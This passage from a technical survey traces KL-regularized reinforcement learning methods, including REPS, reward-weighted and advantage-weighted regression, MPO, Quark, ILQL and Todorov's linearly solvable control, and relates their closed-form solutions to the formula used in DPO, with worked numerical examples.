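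### The optimization problem and its solution

Let $P(x' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$, and let $\mu(x)$ be the share of time that the robot spends in state $x$ in the long run. The data give an observed distribution $q(x,y)$ over pairs of states and actions. REPS chooses $\pi$ and $\mu$ together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\mu} \sum_{x,y} \mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x,y} \mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{q(x,y)} \le \varepsilon,$$

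$$\sum_{x,y} \mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,P(x' \mid x,y) = \mu(x') \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

The probabilities must also sum to one. The user chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest divergence allowed in one update. The last line, the stationarity constraint, requires the robot to arrive in each state as often as it is there. Without this constraint, the solution could assign nearly all the robot's time to a high-reward state that no policy can keep the robot in.

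Every state adds a constraint and therefore a Lagrange multiplier, which we can write as $V(x)$. When there are too many states for this, Peters and colleagues require only that the averages of some chosen features $\phi(x)$ match, which makes $V(x) = \theta^\top \phi(x)$ a linear function with a few coefficients. From here on, $\theta$ stands for these coefficients. The multiplier on the KL bound is $\beta$, which they write as $\eta$. Setting derivatives to zero, as in the single-input case, gives

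$$\mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \propto q(x,y)\, \exp\!\big(\delta(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \delta(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,y)\,V(x') - V(x).$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the Bellman error. It adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so it is positive when an action turns out better than $V$ predicted. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the action probabilities in the data, we get the new policy by dividing by the total for each state:

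$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\delta(x,y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(\delta(x,y')/\beta)}.$$

This is the exponentiated-reward optimum with the Bellman error in place of the reward. The values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ come from minimizing the dual function

$$g(\theta, \beta) = \beta\varepsilon + \beta \log \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\, \exp\!\big(\delta_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

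which is convex, so a standard optimizer can find the minimum. (The conference version misprints the derivatives of $g$. A later author's copy corrects them.) As in the single-input case, minimizing over $\beta$ makes the update use exactly the permitted divergence. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the average change in the features from one state to the next under the new distribution, and setting it to zero enforces stationarity.

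In *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (2013), Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters interpret $\beta$ as a temperature. Van Hoof and colleagues see an advantage in REPS recomputing $\beta$ at each update, because similar methods need a hand-designed schedule for lowering it.

The fitted $V$ gives actions credit for the states they lead to and also acts as a baseline. The term $-V(x)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels from the policy, but it still affects how much time the solution assigns to each state.

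### A two-state example

One of the test problems in the 2010 paper is small enough to solve by hand. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 2 gives 2, and switching gives 0. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses at random, so that each of the four state–action pairs makes up a quarter of the data and the average reward is 0.75. With $\varepsilon = 0.34$ nats, the multiplier $\beta$ is 1, and one exact update raises the average reward to 1.45. The updated policy spends 69% of its time in state 2 and, when there, chooses to stay 88% of the time.

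The update also makes the robot stay in state 1 more often, 73% of the time instead of 50%, although leaving would be better in the long run. Stationarity requires as many moves from state 1 to state 2 as from state 2 to state 1. The two moves are equally common in the data and have the same reward, so they remain balanced only if $V$ is the same for both states, and then the update gives no extra weight to reaching state 2. If the penalty applied only to the choice of actions, with the same $\beta$, the optimal policy would leave state 1 about 64% of the time. So $V$ need not rank states by the reward that a good policy could earn from them, even though the literature calls it a value function.

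Van Hoof and colleagues argue for bounding the state frequencies too, because a small change in a policy can greatly change which states a robot visits. They cite a 2014 experiment by Rudolf Lioutikov and colleagues in which this bound worked better than a bound on the policy alone when steps were fairly large. They also describe a variant that returns the robot to a starting state at random times, so that getting from a poor state to a good one counts toward the objective.

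### The logarithmic form

When each update starts from the previous policy, that policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For this case, Peters and colleagues also print the update in logarithms. In the present notation it is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\delta(x,y) - b(x).$$

"Relative Entropy Policy Search" gives an "intuitive interpretation" of the update, in which an action's log-probability rises by its scaled Bellman error minus a baseline similar to the mean. The baseline is in fact the logarithm of the normalizing sum, $b(x) = \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(\delta(x,y)/\beta)$. It is never below the average of $\delta/\beta$ under the old policy, and is close to that average when $\beta$ is large.

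Moving one term to the other side gives

$$\delta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\, b(x),$$

which is the formula that Rafailov and colleagues used in DPO, with $\delta$ for the reward and $b(x)$ for $\log Z(x)$. So the inverted formula was in print in 2010 in all but use. Peters and colleagues had no reason to solve for $\delta$. They computed it from observed rewards and the fitted $V$, and the policy was the unknown.

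A later version of REPS comes even closer. In the contextual version that Deisenroth and colleagues describe, a robot observes a context $x$, such as the target of a throw, and then picks the parameters $y$ of an entire movement. The choice doesn't affect the next context, just as a language model's response doesn't affect the next prompt in ordinary training. The sum over next states disappears, and the survey gives the baseline explicitly:

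$$V(x) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The baseline $V(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the optimal value of the KL-penalized problem. Subtracting it from $r(x,y)$ gives the log-ratio reward. The survey interprets $V(x)$ as a value function and uses it to compare movements across contexts of different difficulty. It doesn't use the relation to infer rewards from a policy.

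### Experiments

Peters and colleagues first compared REPS with an ordinary policy gradient and a natural-gradient method on three toy problems. One was the two-state problem. Another was a chain of five states in which the learner could return to the start at any time for a reward of 2, or forgo rewards until it reached the last state, which gave a reward of 10 per step. The third joined two such chains, one of which ended in a reward of only 5. A person can easily see the best policy, but a method that improves in small steps tends to converge on collecting the immediate reward of 2.

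*Relative Entropy Policy Search* tuned the gradient methods for maximum performance, started all the methods from the same random policies, and averaged the results over 150 runs. REPS did best on all three problems, and the natural gradient outperformed the ordinary one. But the learning curves plot performance against the number of policy updates, which favors a method that does more work in each update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced a successor that bounds only the change in the policy. It criticizes the "costly nonlinear optimization" that REPS needs for each update.

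The next test was the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Using the same features, REPS learned significantly faster than SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of each action from successive steps. According to Peters and colleagues, this is because SARSA's value estimates converge more slowly and because REPS multiplies by the previous policy, so the probability of a bad action shrinks at every update.

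The last experiment simulated robot table tennis. The robot had a large set of ready-made strokes, and REPS trained the component that selects and blends them for each incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. From a starting policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, learning could stall early at about 39%. With a better starting policy, success rates reached up to 59%. The bound therefore did not prevent premature convergence, the problem that motivated the method, and the results depended heavily on the initial data. Researchers have also applied REPS to tetherball, beer pong and ball-in-a-cup, according to *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues, 2021).

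### Random transitions

The Bellman error contains an average over possible next states, but a robot usually sees only one outcome of each action. The sample-based version of REPS uses that single outcome. This biases the result toward risky actions, because the exponential gives lucky outcomes too much weight. For example, suppose two actions have the same immediate reward, but one always leads to a state worth 1 and the other is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or 2. Their Bellman errors are equal, so they should get the same weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, however, single samples give the risky action an average weight 3.8 times as large.

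Deisenroth and colleagues found that the bias mattered little unless the system was very noisy. Van Hoof and colleagues, however, wrote that single samples work well only in deterministic environments, and estimated the average from similar transitions instead. Using single samples also biases the gradient of the dual. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that gradient methods still converge, but their guarantee is much weaker with sampled transitions. The number of steps needed to guarantee half the error in the final policy rises by a factor of 4 with exact gradients and 256 with sampled ones.

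Text generation avoids this problem. Once the model has picked a token, the next state is the text so far plus that token, so there is nothing random to average over.

### Differences from language-model training

The bound in REPS covers states as well as actions, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_q) + \sum_x \mu(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

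where $\mu_q$ is the share of each state in the data. If $x$ is a prompt, training leaves its frequency unchanged, so the first part is zero and the second is the usual KL term. Within a response, each partial text is a state and the complete text is a path. The language-model penalty is therefore closer to the path divergence of Bagnell and Schneider than to the bound in REPS.

The reference in REPS also changes during learning, whereas in RLHF it is usually fixed. REPS uses either the last policy or whatever distribution produced the data. Van Hoof and colleagues start with a broad, exploratory policy and want it to become almost deterministic as learning proceeds, which it typically does.

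Some recent work still uses the name REPS but no longer bounds the change in state frequencies. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives its update from REPS, but fixes the state frequencies at those of the last policy and limits only the average divergence between policies. The solution is then the last policy multiplied by the exponential of each action's estimated long-term value over $\beta$, and normalized by a separate partition function for each state.

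With continuous actions, these formulas give new probabilities only for the actions the robot has tried. To take any other action, the robot needs a parametrized policy fitted to those samples. Deisenroth and colleagues fit one by maximum likelihood, weighting each sample by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

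## Weighted regression: fitting a policy to exponentiated rewards

The last step of REPS, fitting a policy to weighted samples, can also be used alone as a learning method. Weighted regression draws outputs from a known policy, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and trains a new policy to imitate the outputs in proportion to their weights. The training step is ordinary maximum likelihood, the same procedure used to train a language model to imitate text.

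### The projection behind the method

Suppose we draw $n$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an input $x$. Weighted regression chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \exp\!\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

With equal weights, $\pi$ would simply imitate $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With exponential weights it imitates $\pi^*$, although none of the samples came from $\pi^*$. To see why, write out the divergence from the target to the policy:

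$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Only the last sum depends on $\pi$. Substituting the closed form for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and for a single input the factor $1/Z(x)$ does not change which policy is best. Maximizing the weighted likelihood therefore minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which projects $\pi^*$ onto the set of policies the network can represent.

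In the earlier example, three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. A thousand samples from the reference policy contain about 500, 300 and 200 copies of these responses. If each sample is weighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta = 1$, the three responses receive 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 of the total weight, which are the optimal probabilities.

A policy's KL-penalized objective falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is the divergence in the opposite direction. If the network can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy. Otherwise, minimizing them can produce very different policies. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, and its policy is a normal distribution over steering angles. The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ is large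 if $\pi$ gives very low probability to actions that are common under $\pi^*$, so the best fit covers both sides and its mean is straight ahead, into the obstacle. The reverse divergence is large if $\pi$ often takes actions that are very rare under $\pi^*$, so the best fit covers only one side.

### From relative payoffs to reward-weighted regression

The approach began without an exponential. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989, the relative payoff procedure. In the simplest case, a single choice among several outputs with positive rewards, the rule multiplies each probability by its reward and renormalizes:

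$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[r(y')]}.$$

The new expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$ under the old policy, which is never less than $\mathbb{E}[r]$. Dayan and Hinton showed when the procedure is guaranteed not to lower the expected reward even if it changes the parameters a lot, a guarantee that gradient methods lack for large steps. Their proof relates the procedure to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating unobserved quantities (the E-step) and refitting a model to those estimates (the M-step). Sabes and Jordan's *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching* had already proposed matching a network's output probabilities to a distribution derived from the reward.

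When we multiply each probability by the raw reward, adding a constant to every reward changes the result. In the three-response example, one update changes the probabilities to 0, 0.43 and 0.57. If every reward were higher by 100, the same update would give 0.497, 0.301 and 0.203, close to the starting probabilities. Exponentiating the reward avoids this, because the added constant becomes a common factor that cancels when we renormalize.

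In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) turned the idea into a method for controlling robot arms. The task was to find motor commands that move a robot's hand along a desired path. An arm with many joints can do this in infinitely many ways, so the reward favors commands close to a default behavior. Engineers can calculate the best commands from a model of the arm's mass and forces, but small errors in the model can make the arm unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted the robot to learn the commands without one.

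Their reward had no lower limit, so they needed a transformation $u$ that made it positive. For one input, the EM argument uses the inequality

$$\log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, u(x,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\big[\log u(x,y) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big],$$

which holds for any distribution $q$. The E-step picks the $q$ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible for the current policy. The M-step then keeps $q$ fixed and picks the policy that maximizes the right-hand side.

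They chose $u = \tau \exp(-\tau r)$ for positive $r$. Since $u$ falls as $r$ rises, their $r$ behaves as a cost, which we can write as $c$, and $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. The E-step then gives

$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-c(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The samples already come from the old policy, so each sample's weight is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The M-step then chooses the policy that maximizes the weighted log-likelihood. When the policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in some features of the state, this is weighted least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no learning rate.

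A second M-step adjusts the reward transformation. In the present notation, it replaces $\beta$ by the weighted average cost of the samples:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-c_i/\beta}\, c_i}{\sum_i e^{-c_i/\beta}}.$$

As the policy improves and costs fall, $\beta$ falls too, so the weights still separate the better samples from the worse ones. In an example with one state variable and one action variable, this adaptation made learning four times as fast as a fixed transformation and helped it avoid local minima.

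Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms. Starting from random movements, an arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of real-time training, with motor commands almost identical to the calculated optimum. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed its path almost as accurately, but its commands were further from the optimum. The averaging problem of the forward KL arose here too, because the average of two valid commands can be invalid. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the arm's positions and velocities into regions small enough for averages to remain valid and learned a separate linear controller in each.

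The paper contains no explicit KL penalty and no limit on how far the policy may change, although Rafailov and colleagues cite it for the solution to the KL-constrained problem. Its E-step has the same form as that solution, with the previous policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is implicit in the inequality, whose right-hand side equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\log u] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$. This is the KL-penalized objective divided by $\beta$, up to a constant. Peters and Schaal used this expression as a tool for maximizing the expected transformed reward and did not present it as an objective in its own right.

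### Whole movements and neural networks

Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, extended the approach from single actions to whole movements. They stated the projection explicitly, choosing the new policy to minimize the KL divergence from the reward-weighted distribution of past movements to the policy's own distribution. A direct extension of reward-weighted regression did worse than every other method they tried on two simple reaching tasks. One likely reason is that it adds random noise to the action at every time step. This noise makes the updates more variable as movements get longer and can damage a robot.

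Kober and Peters's own method, PoWER, adds the noise to the parameters of the movement instead. It requires positive rewards, which they ensured in several experiments by exponentiating the rewards. PoWER also discards all but the best attempts, because many low-reward attempts together can carry enough weight to bias the update. With PoWER, a real seven-joint robot arm learned ball-in-a-cup, a game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. The robot started from one human demonstration, which it could not reproduce successfully. It first caught the ball after 42 to 45 attempts, succeeded regularly after about 75, and succeeded every time after 100. In the researchers' experience, nine-year-olds first succeed after about 35 attempts but are much less consistent afterwards.

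Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, applied the two steps to neural networks. Their method, MPO, first learns a function $Q(x,y)$ that predicts the total future reward after taking action $y$ in state $x$. The E-step samples several actions for each state and weights them by $\exp(Q/\beta)$. It sets $\beta$ by minimizing a dual function like the one in REPS, which keeps the weighted distribution's average KL divergence from the old policy within a chosen limit. The M-step fits a network to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit to prevent overfitting to the sample.

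Abdolmaleki and colleagues also pointed out that maximizing the EM bound over $q$ is a KL-regularized reinforcement learning problem, which Peters and Schaal had left implicit. MPO controlled a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, and they reported that it often learned about ten times faster than the best existing methods. A group at Berkeley later tried to include MPO in a comparison but could not find or write an implementation that reproduced the published results.

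### Advantage-weighted regression

That group, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, aimed for something simpler. Their method, AWR, fits one network to predict future reward and another to imitate weighted actions. The advantage $A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$ is the future reward $R$ after action $y$ minus the average future reward $V$ from that state under the policy that collected the data. With the data-collecting policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, AWR approximately solves

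$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where states $x$ occur as often as they do in the data. A Lagrange multiplier gives the optimum, Equation 8 of the paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

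So the complete formula, partition function included, was in print in October 2019 in a form very close to the one in the DPO paper. Peng and colleagues then projected it onto the network by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which led to the regression objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

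In practice, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a mixture of many past policies. Each round adds about 2,000 new samples to a store of the latest 50,000, so a sample stays in use for roughly 25 rounds. Peng and colleagues kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 instead of computing it from a bound. They also capped every weight at 20, because occasional huge weights made training unstable. With $\beta = 0.05$, every action with an advantage of 0.15 or more gets this maximum weight.

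### The missing partition function

The regression objective is not quite the projection. With many states, the exact version is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]\right].$$

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR) drops the factor $1/Z(x)$ between Equations 9 and 10. Its appendix repeats the derivation, including $Z(x)$ in one line and omitting it from the next without explanation. As a result, AWR minimizes the average of $Z(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ over states, which gives more weight to states with a larger partition function $Z(x)$.

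The omission is harmless if the network can match $\pi^*$ in every state, but the extra weight matters when the network has to compromise between states. The average advantage in a state is zero, so $Z(x)$ is at least 1, and it grows with the spread of the advantages. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that two states each have two equally likely actions. If the advantages are $-0.5$ and $0.5$ in the first state and $-2$ and $2$ in the second, then $Z$ is 1.13 in the first and 3.76 in the second, so AWR gives the second state 3.3 times the weight of the first. This may be useful, since the choice of action matters more in the second state, but it does not follow from the constrained problem.

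The omission also helps explain why subtracting $V(x)$ is so important in AWR. In the exact projection, subtracting it would make no difference because $V(x)$ would cancel against $Z(x)$, but AWR leaves out the $1/Z(x)$ factor. Suppose that two actions lead to future rewards of 0 and 1 in one state, and of 10 and 11 in another. The rewards differ by 1 in both states, but weights based on the raw future reward would make the second state count about 22,000 times as much when $\beta = 1$. Subtracting $V(x)$ makes the two states count equally. Peng and colleagues attribute the baseline to their objective, which is improvement over the old policy instead of total reward. But when the state frequencies are fixed, the two objectives differ only by a constant and have the same exact solution.

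Restoring the factor is difficult with robot data, which usually contain only one action for each exact state. With only one action, the simplest estimate of $Z(x)$ is that action's own weight, and dividing by it would make every weight equal to 1. MPO avoids this problem because its learned $Q$ can score several actions in the same state. A language model can likewise generate several responses to the same prompt.

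### Benchmarks and fixed datasets

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with several other methods on standard simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) was one of the strongest. The table shows average final returns over five training runs.

| Task | PPO | SAC | Reward-weighted regression | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
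| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 121 | – | 185 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |

AWR outperformed PPO on all six tasks. It beat SAC or came within 2% of it on three of the five tasks where both were tested, but it needed more data than SAC and remained far behind on Humanoid. The plain reward-weighted method did poorly on most of the tasks. When Peng and colleagues removed components of AWR one at a time, the baseline and the stored data from past policies mattered most. Stores of 5,000 samples could make learning unstable. Larger stores, up to 500,000 samples, kept learning stable but could slow it down, because the reference then changes more slowly.

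The gap between AWR and reward-weighted regression depended on the task. In a test of imitating recorded movements, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, AWR scored 0.77 on a humanoid's spinning kick, compared with 0.70 for PPO and 0.05 for reward-weighted regression. All three scored 0.86 on a simulated dog's trot.

AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues trained it on a million time steps per task, recorded from SAC-trained policies. AWR matched or exceeded the policies that had produced the data, and did about as well as two methods designed for this setting. PPO did poorly, and simple imitation often beat SAC. Methods like SAC can go wrong because they choose actions that are absent from the data, for which their value estimates may be badly wrong. AWR trains the policy only on actions in the data.

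Several later methods for fixed datasets kept the exponential weights. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) describes how these methods are related. AWAC replaces observed future rewards with a learned $Q$, and CRR also tries weighting functions other than the exponential. ABM first fits a policy to the data by a weighted regression much like AWR's. It then uses that policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, penalizing the final policy for diverging from it. MARWIL had applied exponentially weighted imitation to recorded data from complex games in 2018, before AWR.

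### Limits of learning from weighted samples

Training only on recorded actions also restricts what the policy can learn. Kozakowski and colleagues proved that if the data contain just one action for each state, AWR learns to copy the data. A state with one recorded action $y$ contributes $w \log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the objective, where $w$ is a positive weight. This term is largest when $\pi(y \mid x) = 1$, whatever the value of $w$, so the reward has no effect. The proof assumes a policy flexible enough to treat every state separately. Real networks generalize between similar states, so the weights can still affect what they learn. But the assumption of one action per state is realistic for robots, and a dataset with one response per prompt also satisfies it.

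To test whether the problem occurs in practice, they built a game in which the player sees a row of bits and flips one at a time for five turns. Changing a 0 to a 1 earns a point, and the reverse loses one. The best strategy is obvious, but with a long row almost every state is new. AWR's performance began to decline at 8 bits, and at 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one 0. Their method, QWR, which uses a learned $Q$ to compare several actions in each state, still did well at 30 bits. QWR also did better on standard tasks with only 100,000 interactions. On Hopper, for example, its median return was 1,758, compared with 110 for AWR.

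A related limitation is that every weight is positive, so weighted regression pushes up the probability of every sampled output, including the worst ones. A bad output becomes less likely only because the others are pushed up more. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, each sample of the worst response has a weight of 1, compared with 7.4 for the best. If all the samples for a prompt are poor, the policy still learns to imitate them. PPO, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of outputs with a negative advantage.

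A small $\beta$ reduces the influence of bad samples, but then a few samples carry most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give a roughly equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{Z(x)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(2r(x,y)/\beta)\big]} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

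In the three-response example, the effective fraction is 0.57 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.21 at $\beta = 0.25$, so a thousand samples have an effective sample size of about 570 and 210, respectively. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fraction approaches 0.2, the reference probability of the best response, as does the acceptance rate of rejection sampling.

The effective fraction also limits how far one round of weighted regression can usefully move a policy. By Jensen's inequality, the fraction is at most $\exp(-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}))$. When the target is 1 nat from the reference, at most 37% of the sample is effective. Ziegler and colleagues let some of their language models move 10 nats from the reference, and for a target at that distance, a million samples from the reference would have an effective sample size of at most about 45.

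Reward-weighted regression, MPO and AWR avoid this by moving in small steps and sampling again from the improved policy. With unchanged weights, however, the reference then moves too, and nothing ties the policy to its starting point. To keep the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while sampling from a newer policy $\pi_k$, one has to weight each sample by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

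Both probabilities are easy to compute for a language model, and methods that train language models toward a target distribution use this kind of correction.

### Language models before DPO

Two methods from 2022 applied related ideas to language models without using exponential weights to train the policy. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorted generated texts by reward into five equal groups and put a special token for the group before each text's prompt. The model learned to imitate every group given its token, with a KL penalty for leaving the original model. Users then got good text by supplying the best group's token. The model could thus learn from low-reward texts what bad text looks like, without becoming more likely to produce it when given that token. In a test with 25 continuations per prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 52% for the original GPT-2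 model, 4.4% for PPO and 3.5% for Quark. Human raters picked Quark and PPO as the less toxic equally often on these prompts, but picked Quark more often (15% to 8%) on creative-writing prompts, which were not used in training.

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) tried AWR's weighted training on language models and found it "somewhat unstable", probably because the weights made the gradients too variable. Their method, ILQL, instead learns $Q$ and $V$ for each token from a fixed dataset and leaves the imitation model unchanged. At generation time, it multiplies each token's probability by $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$ and renormalizes. This applies the closed-form solution directly, one token at a time, so the partition function is only a sum over the vocabulary. The drawback is that generating each token requires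 running the value network as well as the language model.

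## KL control, from linearly solvable problems to pretrained sequence models

ILQL's rule for adjusting one token at a time has an older counterpart in KL control, a branch of control theory that penalizes a policy for its KL divergence from a prior policy. Control theorists adopted this penalty in the 2000s mainly for convenience, because it turns a hard nonlinear problem into a linear one. Their prior was usually simple, such as a random walk. In 2016, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a pretrained neural network as the prior, and Ziegler and colleagues followed their example with GPT-2 in 2019.

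### Linearly solvable control

In an ordinary control problem, the controller picks from a fixed set of actions, such as moving left or right, and each action determines the probabilities of the next states. The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum over actions, so standard methods solve it by repeated approximation.

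In 2006, Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, did away with the menu. His controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. In the present notation, the output $y$ is then the next state itself, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ describes the passive dynamics, meaning how the system moves when the controller does nothing. Todorov works with costs instead of rewards and sets $\beta$ to 1. Each step from state $x$ costs

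$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ can be any function that measures how undesirable the state is. Without the KL term the problem would be trivial, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out, because the best controller would jump straight to the lowest-cost state. The term also excludes physically impossible moves, since a move with passive probability zero would have infinite cost.

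*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. The optimal controller biases the coin so that heads has probability $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.27, and its total cost is 0.38. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5, and forcing tails every time costs $\log 2$, or 0.69.

With many steps, the controller also has to consider where each move leads. Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ until the system reaches a goal, and define the desirability of the state as $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$. Choosing the next state is then the familiar one-input problem with $-v(y)$ as the reward, so the solution is

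$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, z(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, z(y')}.$$

The minimum cost of the choice is minus the logarithm of the denominator. Adding the state cost gives $v(x) = q(x) - \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, z(y)$, and exponentiating both sides gives

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, z(y).$$

The equation no longer contains a maximum over actions and is linear in $z$, so a problem with $n$ states becomes $n$ linear equations. Todorov first derived the optimal policy with Lagrange multipliers. His 2009 supplement instead collects terms into a KL divergence, using the same algebra that proves the closed form for a single input.

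For example, suppose a robot wanders in a corridor with three positions, and the goal is at one end. From the middle, the passive dynamics take it to the goal or to the far end with equal probability. From the far end, it moves to the middle or stays put, again with equal probability. Each step before the goal costs 1. The goal has desirability 1, so the equations are

$$z_{\text{mid}} = e^{-1}\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_{\text{far}}\big), \qquad z_{\text{far}} = e^{-1}\big(\tfrac12 z_{\text{mid}} + \tfrac12 z_{\text{far}}\big).$$

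They give $z_{\text{mid}} = 0.192$ and $z_{\text{far}} = 0.043$. The optimal controller moves toward the goal 96% of the time from the middle and 82% of the time from the far end. The expected total costs are 1.65 and 3.14, compared with 4 and 6 under the passive dynamics.

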